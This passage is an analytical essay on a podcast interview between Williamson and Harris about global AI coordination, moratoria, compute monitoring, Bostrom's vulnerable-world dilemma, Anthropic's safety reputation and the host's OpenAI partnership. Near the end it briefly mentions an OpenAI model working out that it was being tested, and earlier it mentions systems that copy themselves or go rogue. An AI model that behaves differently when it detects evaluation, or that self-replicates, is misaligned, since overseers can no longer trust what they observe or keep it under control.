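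With a fine of 2 for racing, a company that races now gets 2 if the other is careful and loses 1 if the other races too, so it does better by being careful in both cases. But if one company is in a country without the fine, it will still race, and the careful company will get nothing. Williamson therefore told Harris that AI needs global coordination.

Williamson said little about what the rules should be. Harris wanted AI companies to be liable for harm, and he wanted international limits on systems that copy themselves or go rogue. He argued that enemies had cooperated before, and said that India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty during a shooting war. In fact, they signed it in peacetime, in 1960, but it survived their wars of 1965 and 1971, and India suspended it only in 2025. The treaty is an encouraging example, though training an AI is much easier to hide than diverting a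 river.

Williamson described what should come from above as a "pan-national global movement". A movement is an odd thing to call top-down, since it consists of the same users who have a reason to keep using the product. He had partly answered this objection earlier, with the example of a parent who worries about being the only one at the school to keep a child off social media. Such a parent might act if she knew that the others felt the same way. Harris hoped that a large online vote on AI would reveal such agreement, and Williamson described the aim as making "transparent common knowledge".

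### Why AI is harder to give up

Williamson thought Harris had an easier job campaigning against social media, because people notice that it makes them feel worse. Williamson keeps social media on a second phone he calls his "cocaine phone" and uses his "kale phone" for messages. But if someone asked him to take ChatGPT off his phone, he said, "I'd need it."

He argued that people who gave up AI would lose some quality of life, because they would take longer to fix their cars and find it harder to understand their medical documents. He guessed that this was why Harris wasn't asking people to cancel their accounts, and Harris confirmed that he wasn't asking them to.

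Williamson also uses AI in his business. The Information reported in *A Podcaster Develops AI to Search His Own Episodes* that he had hired a software engineer to build a retrieval-augmented generation system. The system would search his transcripts and blog posts for passages relevant to a question and give them to a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which would write the answer.

His claim that few people find AI a net negative is compatible with opinion polls in which most Americans have said they want AI development to go more slowly. That preference concerns the pace of development, not people's own experience with AI, so someone can find ChatGPT useful and still want its maker to slow down.

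The polls are more of a problem for his claim that every incentive points the same way. People who wouldn't give up their chatbot may still support limits on next year's models, especially if they can keep the one they have. Similarly, a driver who likes going fast may vote for a speed limit because it also applies to everyone else.

### Bombs made from sand

Williamson's first doubt about a moratorium, or temporary ban, was that people could get around it on a small scale. He cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for training a strong model with relatively little computing power, and said it seemed possible to use big models to train much smaller replicas. Harris later described one way to do this, called distillation, where developers ask a strong model many questions and train another model on its answers.

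Distillation makes it hard to limit existing abilities to a few groups, but it is less of a threat to a ban on stronger models, because someone has to build a stronger model before anyone can copy it. Cheaper training is more worrying, because if the cost fell far enough, a small group could build a dangerous system from scratch.

Williamson compared AI with the machines that print DNA. He said that trying to make smallpox with one sets off a warning, and "some guys in boots kick your door down". He may have overstated how strict the existing rules are, since much of the screening for dangerous DNA has been voluntary. He thought AI would be harder to police than DNA printing because people could take existing code and build on it in isolation.

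He then turned to what he called Bostrom's old example, in which anyone could make an atomic bomb by putting sand in a microwave. A real bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is very hard to produce. Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that this difficulty was luck, and that a future invention might be as destructive and far easier to make. If one person in a million wanted to use a microwave bomb, there would be about 8,000 would-be bombers in the world, and the police would have to stop nearly all of them.

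AI isn't like that at present, because training the most capable models takes enormous data centres. Williamson was describing what it might become.

### The choice he put to Harris

Williamson asked Harris whether he would turn the rest of the world into a totalitarian state if that made it possible to control what countries and companies did with AI. Williamson said the alternative "would potentially be destruction of humanity". Harris recognised the dilemma from Bostrom's paper and would not choose either option. He wanted a "narrow path" between letting everyone have destructive power and concentrating it in a government that nobody could check.

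Williamson didn't say which he would choose, but he was talking about the first option when he said that power is almost never given back, which he called "a ratchet system". If Williamson is right, Harris would be accepting a certain catastrophe to avoid the risk of another, because a world government that stayed totalitarian forever would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died.

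Governments sometimes give up emergency powers. Britain abolished its wartime identity cards in 1952 and ended food rationing in 1954, but British voters could still remove their government. Harris feared that a state with AI could search every camera feed and private message for its opponents, which would make the state much harder to resist. To counter the ratchet, he proposed building in checks and balances that nobody could remove.

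### Catching a country that cheats

Williamson also asked how anyone would know if a country signed a moratorium and then carried on in secret while the others slowed down. He said the problem made nuclear war "look like child's play".

Harris replied that nuclear weapons had also once seemed impossible to control. In the 1960s Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, said it was too late to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Harris credited satellites, seismic sensors and international inspectors with proving Oppenheimer too pessimistic. Williamson said that making a dangerous technology safe seemed to take more sophistication than inventing it.

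The nuclear precedent is only partly reassuring. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by the end of 1964, and nine have them today. That is far fewer than many people feared, and most people would call it a success. But if Yudkowsky is right that there would be no second chance after a first failure with a superintelligence, a ban on building one would fail as soon as a single country broke it.

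For AI, Harris pointed to a paper from the think tank RAND on how countries could monitor one another's data centres, and to chips that can "attest where they are". In one version of this idea, a trusted computer sends a chip a message, and the chip returns it with a digital signature. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This would help reveal smuggled chips but wouldn't show what they were computing.

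Williamson seemed to find some of this plausible. He suggested watching for heat and electricity use, and said "you can't just run it on a MacBook". He had earlier read out that Meta's planned Hyperion data centre would be four times the size of Central Park, which would be hard to disguise. Harris added that only a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. He listed Denmark among them, but probably meant the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

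Harris conceded that AI research might not always need large clusters of chips. Monitoring is therefore a better answer to Williamson's question about secret research than to the microwave example. It could provide more time, but inspectors would lose track of the work if it could ever be done on a MacBook.

### Whether to pause

Williamson asked Harris whether, if he could coordinate the whole world, he would pause all model development so safety research could catch up. Harris said the people building AI would prefer to slow down. When Williamson pressed him for his own answer, Harris said he would defer to them. Williamson did not say whether he would support a pause.

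He doubted that governments could act in time. He said that new ideas usually take generations to spread, and that people took about 100 years to accept that the Earth goes round the Sun. Harris wanted governments to use AI to find and rewrite outdated laws, but admitted that they would probably also have to slow the technology down.

By August 2026 some leaders of AI companies publicly favoured slowing down. In that month's debate on *Modern Wisdom*, the panel discussed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced models. Summify lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among the people discussed in connection with the letter, but reports no reaction from Williamson.

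The summary sets out a suspicious reading of the letter, in which a slowdown would suit AI companies even if they didn't care about safety. Each new model costs more to build than the last, while most users gain less from it. Companies might therefore earn more by selling existing models widely and building agents that book holidays and handle other tasks online.

Whether the commitment would last matters more than their motives. If the summary is right about the economics, one of the incentives Williamson described in April had weakened. But a company that slows down because slowing is profitable can speed up again when that changes. A law would still bind it, which supports his case for restraint from above. Competition law is another reason to involve governments, since rivals that agree to hold back a product risk being accused of running a cartel.

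The panel also considered a plan for the United States and China to put their data centres in neutral countries. The summary doesn't include a reason, but this arrangement could make cheating easier to detect, because neither country would have to let the other's inspectors onto its own soil.

### Anthropic's "window dressing"

Williamson has been sceptical of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and presents itself as the safety-minded AI company. He told Harris that its incentives seemed to him "exactly the same as they are for everybody else". It needs as much computing power as it can get and has to keep improving its models quickly. He said its talk of safety was "just window dressing on the top of a burning house".

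Williamson credited Scott Alexander with the idea that Anthropic was the AI company most likely to be the Antichrist, because the Antichrist would claim to be on the people's side. Harris agreed that Anthropic's reputation could be dangerous. He compared it to Volvo's reputation for safe cars, and worried that people would think everything was fine if Anthropic won the race.

The usual defence of Anthropic is that a careful company has to stay near the front to have any influence. Harris had explained this earlier, saying that a company that fell behind would lose its investors and its place in policy discussions. Williamson evidently understood the point, because he had responded with a half-remembered song lyric about criticising a club from outside when you can't get in.

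He was right that good intentions don't free a company from competition. But companies with the same incentives can still behave differently, because some leaders will accept losses that others won't. The incentives may also differ somewhat. Just before Williamson's criticism, Harris said that many subscribers had left ChatGPT for Anthropic after Anthropic's recent clash with the Pentagon.

That gives a company a commercial reason to look careful. It has a commercial reason to be careful only if customers can tell the difference, and few of them know how to judge an AI company's safety work. This stronger version of Williamson's complaint applies to any company that sells itself on safety.

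### The OpenAI partnership

Late in the interview Williamson said, "OpenAI is a partner on this show." He added that he had spoken to Altman twice, both times very briefly. His point was that the heads of AI companies have little time for anything except the race.

He didn't say when the partnership began, how much it was worth or what OpenAI received. "Partner" may simply mean advertiser, since he says in an advertisement in the same episode that he "partnered with Function", a company that sells blood tests. In StationLM's transcript, he reads advertisements for Function and three other companies, but none for OpenAI.

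A host might go easier on a company that pays him. Williamson mentioned the partnership only after he had called ChatGPT very useful and criticised Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, by name, so listeners heard both remarks without knowing about it. His criticism, however, was that Anthropic was no better than the rest, which does not favour OpenAI.

Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI had bought TBPN, a technology talk show, partly to shape its own public image. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology, said the company was "trying to control the conversation within the industry". According to The Information, TBPN's hosts were to keep their editorial independence and advise OpenAI on marketing. The purchase shows why people might worry about Williamson's arrangement, but owning a show gives a company far more influence than sponsoring one, and the purchase is no evidence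 that the arrangement has affected him.

He has probably kept some independence. He disclosed the partnership in an episode where Harris called for boycotts of unsafe AI companies and described one of OpenAI's models working out that it was being tested. He had also given Yudkowsky a full episode to argue that companies like OpenAI could kill everyone.

But a sponsorship could also lead a host to avoid some questions, even if he invites critical guests. Comparing how he treated OpenAI before and after the partnership began would be a better test of its influence, but that would require knowing when it began.
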